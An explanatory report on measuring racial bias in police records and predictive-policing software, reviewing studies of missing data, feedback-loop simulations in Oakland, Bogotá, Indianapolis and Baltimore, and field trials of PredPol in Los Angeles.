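A stop database can have blank race fields and also omit some encounters. Kher and Hardin recalculated these limits on estimated discrimination for searches by state patrols, assigning the blank race fields to Black and white drivers in different proportions. Some results fell outside the original limits, which are valid only if no race data are missing or the blanks are completely random. In most cases the estimates still suggested discrimination against Black drivers. This held in Ohio even under the most extreme assignments, but in Colorado the extremes could reverse the result.

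### The dispute over later decisions

The argument seems to undermine every study that relies on police records, since a stop or an arrest always comes first. In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2022) reply that researchers can still measure discrimination in a later decision, even if an earlier one was discriminatory. For example, when a prosecutor decides whether to charge people whom police have arrested, researchers can ask whether the prosecutor would have decided differently if the file had listed a different race.

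Estimating bias in charging from data on arrested people alone requires a condition called subset ignorability. Among arrested people whose files look the same to the researcher, race must be unrelated to how the prosecutor would treat the file if it were marked Black or if it were marked white. This holds if the researcher has everything the prosecutor used. Gaebler and colleagues simulated discriminatory arrests followed by discriminatory charging. Their estimates of bias in charging were accurate when the analysis included the arresting officer's report, however biased the arrests were, and too low when it left the report out.

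The researchers then studied 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black people and 50% of the white people. After they adjusted for the alleged offence, criminal history and other facts, the researchers found that the rate for Black people was 0.8 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. This result depends on how complete the files were. In the extreme case that the researchers missed a factor as influential as all the recorded ones combined, apart from the offence, the true effect could exceed 13 points.

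Knox, Lowe and Mummolo answered an earlier draft in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020). They argue that when the same officer decides both whether to stop someone and whether to use force, subset ignorability holds only if two errors happen to cancel out exactly. One error comes from differences between the people of each race whom police encounter, and the other comes from discriminatory stops. If officers never make stops that discriminate against white people, the condition also requires that police be as likely to use force against jaywalkers as against people committing assault.

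The two groups are partly answering different questions. In the example above, if the records reliably distinguish assault from jaywalking, an auditor comparing only the assault stops finds force rates of 24% and 20%, which correctly measures how officers treat people stopped for the same offence. That difference accounts for four of the seven extra uses of force. The other three follow stops of jaywalkers, and the records contain no white jaywalkers for comparison. If the records do not distinguish the two offences, or if they leave out an officer's suspicion or mood, the comparison is wrong for both questions.

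Gaebler and colleagues' argument is strong when applied to prosecutors, who mostly work from a file. They concede that discrimination in officers' use of force is hard to isolate, because the same officer decides whom to stop and whether to use force. So for stop records, Knox and colleagues' argument is more convincing.

Gaebler and colleagues also point out that any starting point for such an analysis is somewhat arbitrary. Knox and colleagues start when an officer sees someone, but the officer may be patrolling that street because of who lives there. If a forecast led police to double patrols in the Black neighbourhood, officers would use force on 54 Black people instead of 27, but the rate per person seen would still be 2.7%. Knox and colleagues' method would show no change because it takes the deployment of officers as given, a limitation they acknowledge.

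### Officers who meet different people

The assumption that officers meet white and minority civilians in comparable situations is also hard to verify. Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026), in *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, used the same New York stops to test how much the results depend on it. They jointly varied the share of stops that are discriminatory and how much officers in the same patrol area differ in their odds of encountering a minority civilian.

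Suppose two officers share a beat and each stops 100 people. One spends more time near a public housing block, so she stops 60 Black people and 40 white people, and she uses force on 20% of each group. The other stops 40 Black people and 60 white people and uses force on 10% of each group. Together they use force on 16 of 100 Black people and 14 of 100 white people. The records show a racial gap even though neither officer treats Black and white people differently.

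Like Knox and colleagues, Leavitt and colleagues found a substantial racial disparity in force at plausible levels of discrimination in stops. But fairly small differences in whom officers meet would be enough to explain it without any discrimination in the use of force. Leavitt's team used census data to check whether such differences were possible, since officers can choose which streets to patrol but can't change who lives there. In most patrol areas, the population varied enough from place to place to make them possible.

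This shows what would happen if officers' encounters differed in this way, not that they did. An auditor can therefore be more confident that the disparity exists than in any explanation of it. Forecasts could make the problem worse, because officers sent to particular blocks will meet different people than other officers do. If a department also gives those assignments to its most aggressive units, the records will show a larger gap in the use of force.

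### Finding out about encounters without force

Several researchers have tried to estimate how many people police could have stopped or arrested. Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025), in *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, used the fact that some officers in Chicago and Seattle make many more arrests than others. If an officer arrests nearly everyone who could be arrested, the people arrested will have almost the same racial mix as the people at risk. From these differences between officers, they estimated that Black people were about 49% of those at risk of arrest but 56% of those arrested. This suggests that Black people are overrepresented in arrest records compared with those at risk of arrest, as Knox and colleagues' argument implies.

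Knox and colleagues show that an auditor who knew the total number of encounters with minority and with white civilians would not have to guess $\rho$ to estimate the effect of race across all encounters. In the pedestrian example, if the auditor knew that officers had seen 1,000 people of each race, they could divide 27 and 20 by 1,000. The auditor would still have to assume that the encounters were comparable.

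Knox and colleagues doubt that census figures can substitute for these totals, because police often stop people who live elsewhere. They propose using highway cameras, which photograph every passing car. Researchers could match the number plates to stop records to see which drivers police did not stop. They could also measure what officers saw, such as the car's speed and condition.

Leaving out uneventful police work can reverse a result. Science News' *How missing data makes it harder to measure racial bias in policing* describes how Knox and other researchers collected 2.9 million patrol records for nearly 7,000 Chicago officers. Black officers made 24% fewer arrests than white officers patrolling the same neighbourhoods. When the researchers left out shifts without an arrest, Black officers appeared to make 12% more. An invented example shows how. One officer makes 3 arrests on 2 of 10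 shifts, and another makes 4 arrests on 4 of 10 shifts. The first averages fewer arrests per shift (0.3 against 0.4) but more per shift with an arrest (1.5 against 1).

Databases of police killings have a similar gap because they omit people who survive being shot. The criminologists Justin Nix and John Shjarback studied four states that also record injuries and found that about 45% of the people police shot survived. In Florida between 2009 and 2014, police killed Black people at about three times the per capita rate of white people, but injured them at more than five times the rate.

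Body cameras can capture encounters that end without force, which written reports often omit. Science News reports that Knox was working with two police departments to analyse their footage. His team planned to study transcripts for language and tone of voice, and use image-recognition software to detect gestures such as drawing a weapon. They aimed to reconstruct whole encounters, including the moments when an officer could have used force and did not.

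The cameras do not solve the problem of people whom officers see but don't approach. Both departments require officers to switch on the camera when they think an interaction will become official, so officers decide when to record. An auditor could use the footage to compare how officers treat people once an interaction begins, but would still have no record of the jaywalkers officers ignored.

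## Simulating where a forecast would send patrols

An auditor who can't find out whom officers ignored can still test the forecast that sent them out. In a simulation, the auditor runs the program on past or invented crimes, sends imaginary officers to the places it picks, and works out who lives there. Most simulations follow some or all of these steps:

1. Choose a record of crimes, such as a city's drug arrests or its victims' reports.
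2. Run the forecast on that record.
3. Send officers to the areas it ranks highest.
4. Decide which of the day's crimes police learn of, either because an officer discovers them or because a victim reports them.
5. Add those crimes to the record and run the forecast again for the next day.
6. Compare the patrols that each racial group received.

A simulation can produce a feedback loop only if it adds to the record the crimes that officers discover. Some of the studies below skip this step, so they test the forecast but not what happens when police follow it for months.

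### Drug crime in Oakland

The best-known simulation is in Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). They ran PredPol's published algorithm on the Oakland police's drug crime records and noted which squares of the city it would have flagged on each day of 2011. The Markup points out that PredPol had not sold these predictions to anyone.

Lum and Isaac took race from a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents whose make-up matches the census. They combined this list with a 2011 national health survey, in which people report their own drug use, to estimate how many drug users lived in each square, a benchmark that did not depend on the police.

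The map of police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents are poor and non-white, as in other areas. The survey-based map showed drug use spread across the city roughly in line with population. The forecast followed the police records and would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in every group.

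Lum and Isaac then added a feedback loop. Whenever the program targeted a square, they increased the crimes recorded there by 20% and included the extra crimes in later forecasts. The gap between the predicted crime rate in targeted squares and the rate elsewhere kept widening. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows how a loop would work but not how strong it is in practice.

Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and that people do not always take drugs at home. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights research group behind the study, Lum replied that the researchers chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent measure of it. Lum added that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the incidents in the police data were for possession, not dealing. Isaac's doctoral dissertation, *Human in the Loop*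 (2018), also cites emails in which a PredPol lobbyist told San Francisco's police that the company could predict drug crime.

These replies do not address a weakness in the benchmark. A national survey can show that drug use varies with age or income, but not that one Oakland street has more of it than another street with similar residents. The estimated map is therefore smooth partly because of how the researchers made it. Dealing, which the police data include, may be concentrated in far fewer places than use.

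A race-neutral algorithm could still concentrate drug patrols, because the program flags only the top-ranked squares, and those tend to be where the most people live. Isaac and Dixon (2017) therefore go too far in *Why big-data analysis of police activity is inherently biased* when they argue that a truly race-neutral algorithm would have spread drug patrols evenly across Oakland. Suppose 10% of a city's residents use drugs, whatever their race or neighborhood. Ten dense squares have 1,000 residents each, 40% of them Black, and twenty sparse squares have 500 each, 20% of them Black. Everyone else is white. With perfect records of drug use, the program would send every patrol to the dense squares, which contain 67% of the Black residents and 43% of the white ones. Black residents would be 1.6 times as likely as white residents to live in a patrolled square, even though the data were unbiased.

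Some of Oakland's twofold gap could come from density in this way. An auditor could find out how much by running the same program on the survey estimates and comparing the two results.

### The urn model of a feedback loop

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Danielle Ensign and colleagues worked out when a feedback loop runs away. They modelled patrols with an urn containing one ball for each recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Each day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to that area and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The officer finds crime at each area's true rate, so the officer in the model is not prejudiced.

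If both areas have the same amount of crime, the police never find that out. An urn that starts with one ball of each colour can settle at any split of patrols between 0% and 100%, and every split is equally likely. If the crime rates differ, the next recorded crime comes from B with probability

$$\frac{n_B \lambda_B}{n_A \lambda_A + n_B \lambda_B}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of balls and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the chances that a visiting officer finds a crime. The crime rate counts twice here, because $n_B$ already reflects B's past crime. Ensign and colleagues prove that with rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, patrols eventually all go to B.

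Suppose a department makes the same number of patrols every month and divides them between A and B in proportion to the crimes officers discovered in each the month before. The ratio of B's patrols to A's then grows by a factor of 1.1 each month.

| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 48% | 52% |
| 12 | 24% | 76% |
| 24 | 9% | 91% |
| 48 | 1% | 99% |

B has 52% of the crime, so the allocation is correct after one month and gets worse every month after that. The urn itself never discards a record, so its allocation shifts far more slowly. If each area started with 100 recorded crimes, the officer would still spend only about 61% of days in B after more than 600 years. PredPol's forecasts probably shift at a speed between the two, because they give recent crimes extra weight but the company suggests using two to five years of records.

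The urn model has two areas and does not include race. If A is 10% Black, B is 70% Black and they have equal populations, the Black share of the residents under patrol rises from 41% in month 1 to 69% in month 48. An auditor would find a large and growing racial disparity, even though the areas' crime rates differ by one percentage point and officers treat everyone alike.

Victims' reports weaken the feedback loop because they come from both areas wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues tested this with Oakland's figures, treating the survey-based estimates as the true crime rates. The area with the most police records had 609 past incidents and an estimated 3.69 drug crimes a day. A randomly chosen area had 7 past incidents but an estimated 2.36 drug crimes a day. If patrols matched crime rates, the first area would get 61% of them. When only discovered crimes counted, it ended up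 with all of them. When reported and discovered crimes had equal weight, the researchers' formula gives it about 66%, which is much closer to the correct share. The 66% figure assumes that people report crime at its true rate in both areas, but few people report drug use.

Their correction discards some of the discovered crimes. Suppose area A gets 90 patrols and area B gets 10, and officers find a crime on 10% of patrols in both. They discover 9 crimes in A and 1 in B. If the department keeps each crime from A with 10% probability and each crime from B with 90% probability, it adds an average of 0.9 crimes from each area to its data, which matches their equal crime rates.

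A department can do this without changing the software, by filtering its input. In 300 simulated years with PredPol's algorithm, the unfiltered forecasts fluctuated wildly, while the filtered ones stayed around the correct split. The filtered forecasts were still noisy, perhaps partly because the filter discards so many of the discovered crimes, more than 80% in the example. Giving each crime less weight as patrols increase would have the same effect without discarding any.

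Both methods require the department to know where its officers went and which crimes they discovered themselves, and they do not help with crimes that victims in some areas are less likely to report.

### Victims' reports in Bogotá

PredPol and its competitors say their forecasts rely on reports from victims, not arrests. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested whether this removes the bias. They used a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims of crime in half a year, and 13% to 33% of those victims had told the police.

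The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes that matched each district's victimisation rate, then deleted crimes at random until only the reported share remained. They trained one forecast on all the crimes and another on the reported ones. They used each forecast to choose 50 squares a day, about 6% of the city, for 189 days. Patrols did not affect the records, so any error came from reporting rather than a feedback loop.

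The forecast trained on all crimes gave every district about the right number of hot spots. The forecast trained on reported crimes gave Usaquén, where victims reported 13% of crimes, only 20% of the hot spots it should have had, and gave Kennedy, where victims reported 28%, 126% of the right number. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district where few victims went to the police, needed 2.7 times as much true crime as a square in Kennedy before the forecast picked it as a hot spot. A much simpler forecast, a moving average of past crimes in each square, made similar errors.

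Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate gave many districts roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares. Suppose victims in a district report 20% of crimes, and two of its squares have 20 and 15 crimes. By chance, victims report 3 crimes from the first square and 4 from the second. Dividing by 0.2 gives 15 and 20, so the total is right but the police go to the wrong square. Fixing this would require a reporting rate for every square, and no survey is large enough to provide that. Surveys also usually record where victims live, not where the crimes happened.

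The Bogotá survey did not record race, so the study shows that patrols go to the wrong places but not which racial group gains or loses. Wealth did not explain the pattern, since Usaquén is one of the city's richest districts.

American evidence suggests that differences in crime reporting could lead a forecast to send too many or too few patrols to minority neighbourhoods. Akpinar and colleagues cite research finding that people reported 44% of assaults by Black offenders on Black victims, compared with 25% to 33% for other combinations. A forecast trained on such reports would send too many patrols to Black neighbourhoods, even if the police had recorded every report. But Isaac cites a study of Milwaukee which found that minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer 911 calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. A correction based on last year's reporting rates could therefore be wrong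 this year.

Police also decide which reports to write down. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives the example of Kensington, where police tended to turn away reports from white working-class residents, and people in racially mixed areas were less willing to report crimes. Where no local survey exists, an auditor could use the method in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026), which checks whether an area's pattern of reports resembles that of similar areas, although an unusual pattern does not prove that crimes are missing.

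### Equalising patrols in Indianapolis

Mohler, Raje and colleagues, in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, put race into the forecast itself. (Two of them co-founded PredPol.) They used census survey estimates of the white, Black and Hispanic population around each 300-metre square of Indianapolis. For each group $m$ they calculated $p_m$, the share of its members who live in the 50 squares that the program picks on an average day. They then fitted the model by maximising

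$$\log L - \chi \sum_{m > m'} (p_m - p_{m'})^2$$

The first term, the log-likelihood, measures how well the model fits past crimes. The second is a penalty that grows with the difference between the groups' patrol levels, and $\chi$ sets the penalty's weight.

The researchers fitted the model to crimes from 2012 and tested it on crimes from 2013, for aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and car theft. Without the penalty, Black residents got 1.5 to 2.5 times as much patrol per person as white residents, and Hispanic residents got 2 to 4 times as much. With the penalty, patrol per person was nearly equal across the groups for robbery and car theft. For aggravated assault and burglary, it was still 20% to 35% higher for Black and Hispanic residents than for white residents.

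The accuracy score is the share of the city's crime in the chosen squares divided by their share of its area. Squares that cover 1% of a city and contain 10% of its crime score 10. The ordinary model scored 30% to 250% higher than the model penalised for unequal patrols, so the penalised model's squares contained about 25% to 70% fewer crimes. The penalised model still scored between 6 and 15, compared with less than 3 for human analysts in an earlier trial.

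Unlike PredPol's published formula, even the version without the penalty used each area's racial make-up to help predict crime, so its disparities do not measure what PredPol would have done in Indianapolis.

The loss of accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the researchers counted only crimes in police records. If those records exaggerate crime in Black neighbourhoods, part of the lost accuracy was accuracy at predicting the exaggeration. If the records are right, the penalty takes patrols away from Black and Hispanic victims of burglary and assault. Mohler and colleagues raise both possibilities but do not try to determine which applies in Indianapolis.

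### Three forecasts in Baltimore

The fullest simulation is the one that Semsar and colleagues ran on Baltimore's crime records. It starts on 1 January 2019 and lasts 300 days. Each morning a forecast assigns officers to neighbourhoods using the crimes that police know about. The simulation then takes the crimes recorded in the real city that day and decides which ones the imaginary police learn of. Each officer in a neighbourhood has a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, so the chance that $k$ officers detect it is

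$$1 - 0.5^k$$

In the simulation, one officer detects half of a neighbourhood's crimes, two detect 75% and three detect 88%. The detected crimes are added to the record used for the next morning's forecast.

The researchers compared PredPol's formula with two versions of hot spots policing. Both versions place a smooth bump over each past crime on a map and add the bumps together to find the densest areas. One uses the past month of crimes, as police analysts often do, and the other uses a year or more, to match the data PredPol gets. They simulated eight settings, combining 40 or 400 officers, all recorded crimes or only aggravated assaults, and victims who report 40% of crimes or none. They ran each setting 20 times and averaged the results.

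The researchers labelled a neighbourhood Black or white if that was its largest racial group. To measure racial fairness, they calculated the gap between the average Black and the average white neighbourhood in share of officers and in officers relative to crime. They also measured how unevenly officers were spread across all neighbourhoods, regardless of label.

PredPol performed best on average. It detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings, and had the smallest racial gap in officers in five and the smallest racial gap relative to crime in six. The year-long hot spots map usually had the largest racial gaps, and the month-long map always spread officers most unevenly.

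The results over time were less favourable to PredPol. The table shows the number of settings, out of eight, in which each measure got worse during the 300 days.

| Measure | PredPol | Hot spots, one month | Hot spots, one year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness across neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in officers relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in share of officers | 4 | 2 | 2 |

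PredPol's gaps also grew fastest on most measures, although the racial gap in officers changed fastest under the month-long map. By the last day, the year-long map was the most accurate method in six settings. Semsar and colleagues suggest that a longer run might change the ranking.

PredPol's bias shifted officers towards Black neighbourhoods when the simulations used aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when they used all recorded crimes. With all recorded crimes, the places it most often over-policed relative to crime included Mount Vernon and Canton, which are white, and Sandtown-Winchester, which is Black. Even so, Black neighbourhoods received more officers on average in most of the simulations.

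Semsar and colleagues found no link between accuracy and racial fairness in Baltimore, whereas in Indianapolis greater fairness reduced accuracy. The two results are compatible. The Indianapolis researchers changed a single model's choices, which usually lowers accuracy. Semsar and colleagues compared different models, and one model can be both more accurate and fairer than another.

### How far to trust the Baltimore results

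The labels are the most visible simplification, because they compare types of neighbourhood instead of individual residents' exposure to patrols. Each neighbourhood also counts equally, whatever its population. If 50 white neighbourhoods each have 0.2% of the officers and a downtown district, also labelled white, has 10%, the white average is 0.39%, almost double what it would be without downtown. Downtown Baltimore, described in the study as mostly white, received the most officers in most of the simulations. Many people the police meet in a city centre live elsewhere, so heavy patrols there don't necessarily fall on white people.

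The racial gaps are absolute values, so they don't show which group's neighbourhoods get more officers. Suppose the average Black neighbourhood starts with 0.5% of the officers and the average white one with 0.3%, and their shares steadily swap over 300 days. The absolute gap shrinks from 0.2 points to zero and then grows back to 0.2, averaging 0.1. A method that kept a constant gap of 0.15 in favour of one group would look less fair than this one. In every setting where the gap shrank, the researchers found that officers had initially favoured one group and were moving towards the other. They also report which group was gaining officers, but their fairness rankings use the absolute gap.

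The researchers calculate the ratio of officers to crimes for each day, but most neighbourhoods have no aggravated assaults on a given day. To avoid dividing by zero, they add a small constant to both figures. With one officer and no crimes, the ratio is 101 if the constant is 0.01 and 2 if it is 1, so the assault results may depend heavily on this choice.

The single reporting rate matters more. The simulation applies 40% to the whole city, which rules out the differences in reporting between areas that misplaced patrols in Bogotá. It also applies 40% to aggravated assaults, although American victims reported 61% of those in 2018, according to the national survey that Akpinar and colleagues cite. Too low a rate makes the forecast depend more on the crimes officers discover, which strengthens the feedback loop.

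The detection rate probably strengthens it too. It seems very unlikely that one officer would discover half of the thefts in a neighbourhood. In a field experiment in Pittsburgh, also cited by Akpinar and colleagues, officers made four arrests during 20,000 patrols of hot spots. Arrests are only part of what officers record, but the gap is still very large.

The simulation also treats the city's police records as a complete list of crimes. If past policing over-represented crimes in Black neighbourhoods, comparing officers with recorded crime would understate how heavily police patrol those neighbourhoods. Patrols in the simulation never deter crime. There is also no run in which patrols add nothing to the records, so the trends over 300 days mix the effect of the feedback loop with ordinary changes in crime between winter and autumn.

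These problems make the size and speed of the trends unreliable. The finding that crime type can reverse their direction is more reliable, because the assault and all-crime runs share the same city, labels and assumptions. But it comes from one city and one period, and the eight settings are not independent tests because they reuse the same crimes.

### Why Oakland and Baltimore disagree

The Oakland simulation sent too many patrols to Black residents, while the Baltimore one often shifted patrols towards white neighbourhoods. The studies differ in at least three ways, and crime type is the clearest. Baltimore's public file covers Part 1 crimes, which are serious violent and property offences. It contains no drug offences, so "all crimes" excludes the only kind that Lum and Isaac studied. Officers find most drug crimes themselves, while thefts usually come to light when a victim calls, and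 a city's thefts may cluster around its shops and offices.

The studies also used different benchmarks. The Oakland study compared patrols with a survey independent of the police, while the Baltimore study compared them with police records. Suppose an area has 90% of a city's recorded drug crimes but only 50% of its drug users, and a forecast sends it 90% of the patrols. It gets 1.8 times its fair share by the Oakland benchmark and exactly its fair share by the Baltimore one. If Semsar and colleagues had applied their measure to Oakland's drug records, it could have missed much of the bias there.

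The cities may matter too. Baltimore has more Black neighbourhoods than white ones, and its busiest district is labelled white. But nobody has run the same design in both cities, so the effect of the city can't be separated from the other differences between the studies. An auditor could settle this by running the Oakland test on Baltimore's drug arrests and the Baltimore test on Oakland's thefts and assaults.

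### Whether the bias comes from the data or the model

Akpinar and colleagues found that two different forecasts made similar errors when they used the same incomplete reports, which suggests that the errors came from the data. Lum similarly argues in HRDAG's replies to critics that any reasonable model would have made very similar predictions from Oakland's records.

In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) ran PredPol's aftershock formula on crimes scattered at random over a map, with police going to the ten top-ranked areas. Clear hot spots had formed after 48 days. Because there were no real hot spots in the data, they concluded that the model had created them.

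Semsar and colleagues object that if police can cover only ten areas, ten areas will get all the attention however the model ranks them. When Chapman and colleagues removed the feedback from patrols but kept the same formula, the hot spots did not form. This result counts against their conclusion and fits the urn model, in which recorded crime in two identical areas diverges without any theory about how crime spreads, because police record crime only where they go.

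In the Baltimore results, changing either the forecast or the type of crime changed who got the patrols. It helps an auditor to know which repair would work in a given city. Filtering the crimes that officers discover should stop hot spots from forming on the random map, but it would not help in Usaquén, where victims never reported the missing crimes.

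## Measuring arrests when officers follow a forecast

A field trial records what officers do when they reach a forecast area, while simulations depend on assumptions about it. The main randomised evidence on race comes from Los Angeles, where police tested PredPol against their own crime analysts.

### The Los Angeles trial

Mohler and colleagues ran the trial in three police divisions, Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest, between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the software and an analyst separately produced a map of 20 boxes for the division. Officers received one of the two maps at random and were not told which it was. After dropping days when the analyst was away, the researchers had 261 days with the analysts' maps and 249 with the software's.

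In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared arrests on days that had first been studied to measure crime. They disclose that Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

Los Angeles police record race at arrest, either by asking the person or by using the officer's judgement, and the data don't show which. Officers may therefore have recorded some Latino people as white. Because the map was chosen at random each day, such mistakes should be about equally common on both kinds of day, so they are more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one.

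In the table, the first figure in each pair is for analyst days and the second is for software days. The figures cover only Black, Latino and white people. The researchers scaled up North Hollywood's 70 software days to match its 82 analyst days.

| | Foothill | North Hollywood | Southwest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests in the whole division | 1,016 and 1,092 | 1,614 and 1,531 | 2,840 and 2,702 |
| Black share | 11.5% and 10.8% | 14.9% and 14.9% | 66.4% and 67.3% |
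| Latino share | 68.9% and 69.2% | 57.4% and 57.5% | 29.7% and 30.0% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 33 and 61 | 34 and 57 | 102 and 208 |
| Black share | 6% and 15% | 26% and 26% | 70% and 76% |
| Latino share | 70% and 61% | 56% and 54% | 25% and 21% |

Brantingham and colleagues tested whether the race of the people arrested depended on which map officers used. Across whole divisions, the racial shares of arrests were almost identical, and chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 70% of the time. Total arrests did not clearly change either.

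Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on software days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the software's greater accuracy, since its boxes also contained two to three times as many reported crimes. Arrests per reported crime were about the same on comparison and software days in North Hollywood (7.0% and 5.6%) and Southwest (10.3% and 10.7%), but lower on software days in Foothill (14.9% and 8.5%).

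The crime counts behind these percentages look too high. Southwest's 1,937 crimes over 117 software days come to almost 17 a day in 20 boxes, while the city's 180,000 reports a year average only about 23 a day for each of its 21 divisions. If the counts cover more than the test days, the true percentages are higher, although the comparison between the two maps could still hold.

### Small numbers inside the boxes

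The division-wide result is precise, but it is weak evidence about the forecast because most arrests happened outside the boxes. Only 208 of Southwest's 2,702 arrests on software days were inside them. If all 208 had been of Black people, instead of 158, the division's Black share would have risen from 67.3% to 69.1%. That increase is smaller than the comparison's margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points.

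A forecast would have its effect inside the boxes, but few arrests were made there. In Southwest, the Black share of arrests inside the boxes was 6 percentage points higher on software days, but the data are compatible with anything from a 4-point fall to a 17-point rise. The researchers would have needed about 770 arrests inside the boxes on each kind of day to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference. They had 102 on one kind of day and 208 on the other. Their test of all three divisions' boxes found no significant difference, but it could easily have missed one that mattered.

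An auditor who reports only each group's share of arrests can miss a change in the number of people arrested. Across the three divisions combined, Black and Latino people made up 88% of arrests inside the boxes on analyst days and 90% on software days. But the number of Black and Latino people arrested there rose from 149 to 294, and the number of white people rose from 20 to 32.

However, the software did not cause more arrests overall. Across the three divisions, police arrested 4,715 Black and Latino people on analyst days and 4,611 on software days. Arrests seem to have moved into the boxes from elsewhere, which matters to people who live on the chosen blocks.

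Brantingham and colleagues also point out that arrests are an imperfect stand-in for stops, searches and detentions, which may have increased without leading to more arrests. They think this is unlikely, but they had no data to check. They also combined arrests for all offences, although the software forecast only burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. A rise in drug arrests of Black people could therefore cancel out a fall in burglary arrests.

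### Software against analysts

The trial compared boxes chosen by the software with boxes chosen by the analyst. It can show whether the two methods led to different racial mixes of arrests, but not whether either mix was fair.

Suppose that half of a city's offenders belong to minority groups, but police records exaggerate crime in minority neighbourhoods. Analysts and forecasting software both use these records to make patrol maps, and a trial compares the resulting arrests. Over a year, police make 1,000 arrests with each kind of map, and 700 of the people arrested with each are from minority groups. The trial shows no difference, and including more arrests would not change that. If police had arrested offenders in proportion to their numbers, they would have arrested 500 people from minority groups with each map, so both maps led to 200 too many. If the analysts' figure had been 800,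 the trial would have shown that the software reduced the disparity, but the software's figure would still have been 200 too high.

Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not show whether the arrests themselves were biased. They can conclude only that the software did not change arrest rates for Black and Latino people. They also limit this result to forecasts of reported crime. For forecasts that use arrests, discretionary offences or personal information, they say that "pessimism may be warranted".

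Adding days with no map would show how the boxes themselves affect arrests. No trial can include a group of perfectly unbiased officers, so judging fairness would still require an outside benchmark, such as a victim survey.

Semsar and colleagues object that the trial did not examine where police concentrate after long use of the software. The daily draw makes this impossible to measure, because crimes officers discovered on a software day went into the same records the analyst used the next day, so any feedback loop would have affected both maps. A trial that assigned whole divisions to one method for a year, each with its own records, could detect a difference between the methods, but it would need many more than three divisions.

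### Boxes that officers never received

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) came closer to measuring how a box affects the people in it. The study covers an unnamed US jurisdiction of more than a million people, whose police patrolled 24 PredPol boxes per district on each shift. In November 2019 the department added home and commercial burglary to the crimes the software used, which changed the boxes officers received. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes but did not send them out. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers received before the change with similar boxes that were calculated afterwards but never sent to them, adjusting for each box's crime history and for trends in its district.

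Sending a box to officers reduced serious property and violent crime there by about 30%, with no sign that the crime moved to neighbouring boxes. Traffic incidents seemed to rise, but the evidence for this was weaker.

Jabri then compared the change in each group's arrests with the number that would have happened without the box. For serious violent crime, arrests of white people fell, but arrests of Black people did not. This racial difference was only weakly significant inside the boxes (p = 0.085) and clearer when Jabri included the surrounding blocks (p = 0.019). Arrests of Black people in traffic incidents appeared to rise, with no clear change for white or Hispanic people. There was no clear racial difference in arrests for serious property crime.

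A disparity can therefore grow without police arresting any more Black people. If a set of boxes normally produces 20 arrests of Black people and 10 of white people, and with the patrols the white figure falls to 7, the ratio rises from 2 to 2.9. Arrest data cannot show whether officers became more lenient towards white suspects or the patrols deterred white offenders more.

This is consistent with the Los Angeles result. Jabri compared boxes that officers received with boxes that they did not, while the Los Angeles trial compared two sets of boxes that officers received. A forecast could increase the disparity in arrests without increasing it more than an analyst's map does. But Jabri's evidence comes from one city and an early draft, and several of the racial differences are of borderline statistical significance.

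Newer field evidence is scarce. A 2026 review by Semsar and colleagues lists evaluations of real deployments in only three places: Los Angeles, Kent and Memphis. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, says in its overview *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) that hot spots policing has some of the strongest evidence in criminology but that results for other forms of predictive policing are more mixed.

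### Logs of where officers went

Jabri's jurisdiction did not record the location of its patrol cars, so the study measures the effect of sending officers a map, whether or not they followed it. If officers rarely follow the map, a harmful forecast can look harmless. Suppose that visiting every box would double the arrests across all boxes from 100 to 200 over a trial, but officers visit only one box in ten. Arrests then rise only to 110, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The auditor would find no effect, but arrests in the boxes would double if the department later enforced the visits.

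Logs can also help explain a rise in arrests. In Foothill, police made 33 arrests inside the analyst's boxes and 61 inside the software's. If officers spent 100 hours in the first set and 185 in the second, they made arrests at about the same rate, and the extra arrests came from the extra time. If they spent 100 hours in each, something about the software's boxes led them to make arrests 85% more often. Chen and colleagues used phone data to separate the effects of patrol time and arrest rate in six cities.

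Officers in the Los Angeles trial recorded when they entered and left the boxes on their car computers, and the researchers used these times to study crime. At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the software's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the software did better. Brantingham and colleagues compared arrests with reported crimes but not with the time officers spent in the boxes, so we can't tell which explanation applies to Foothill.

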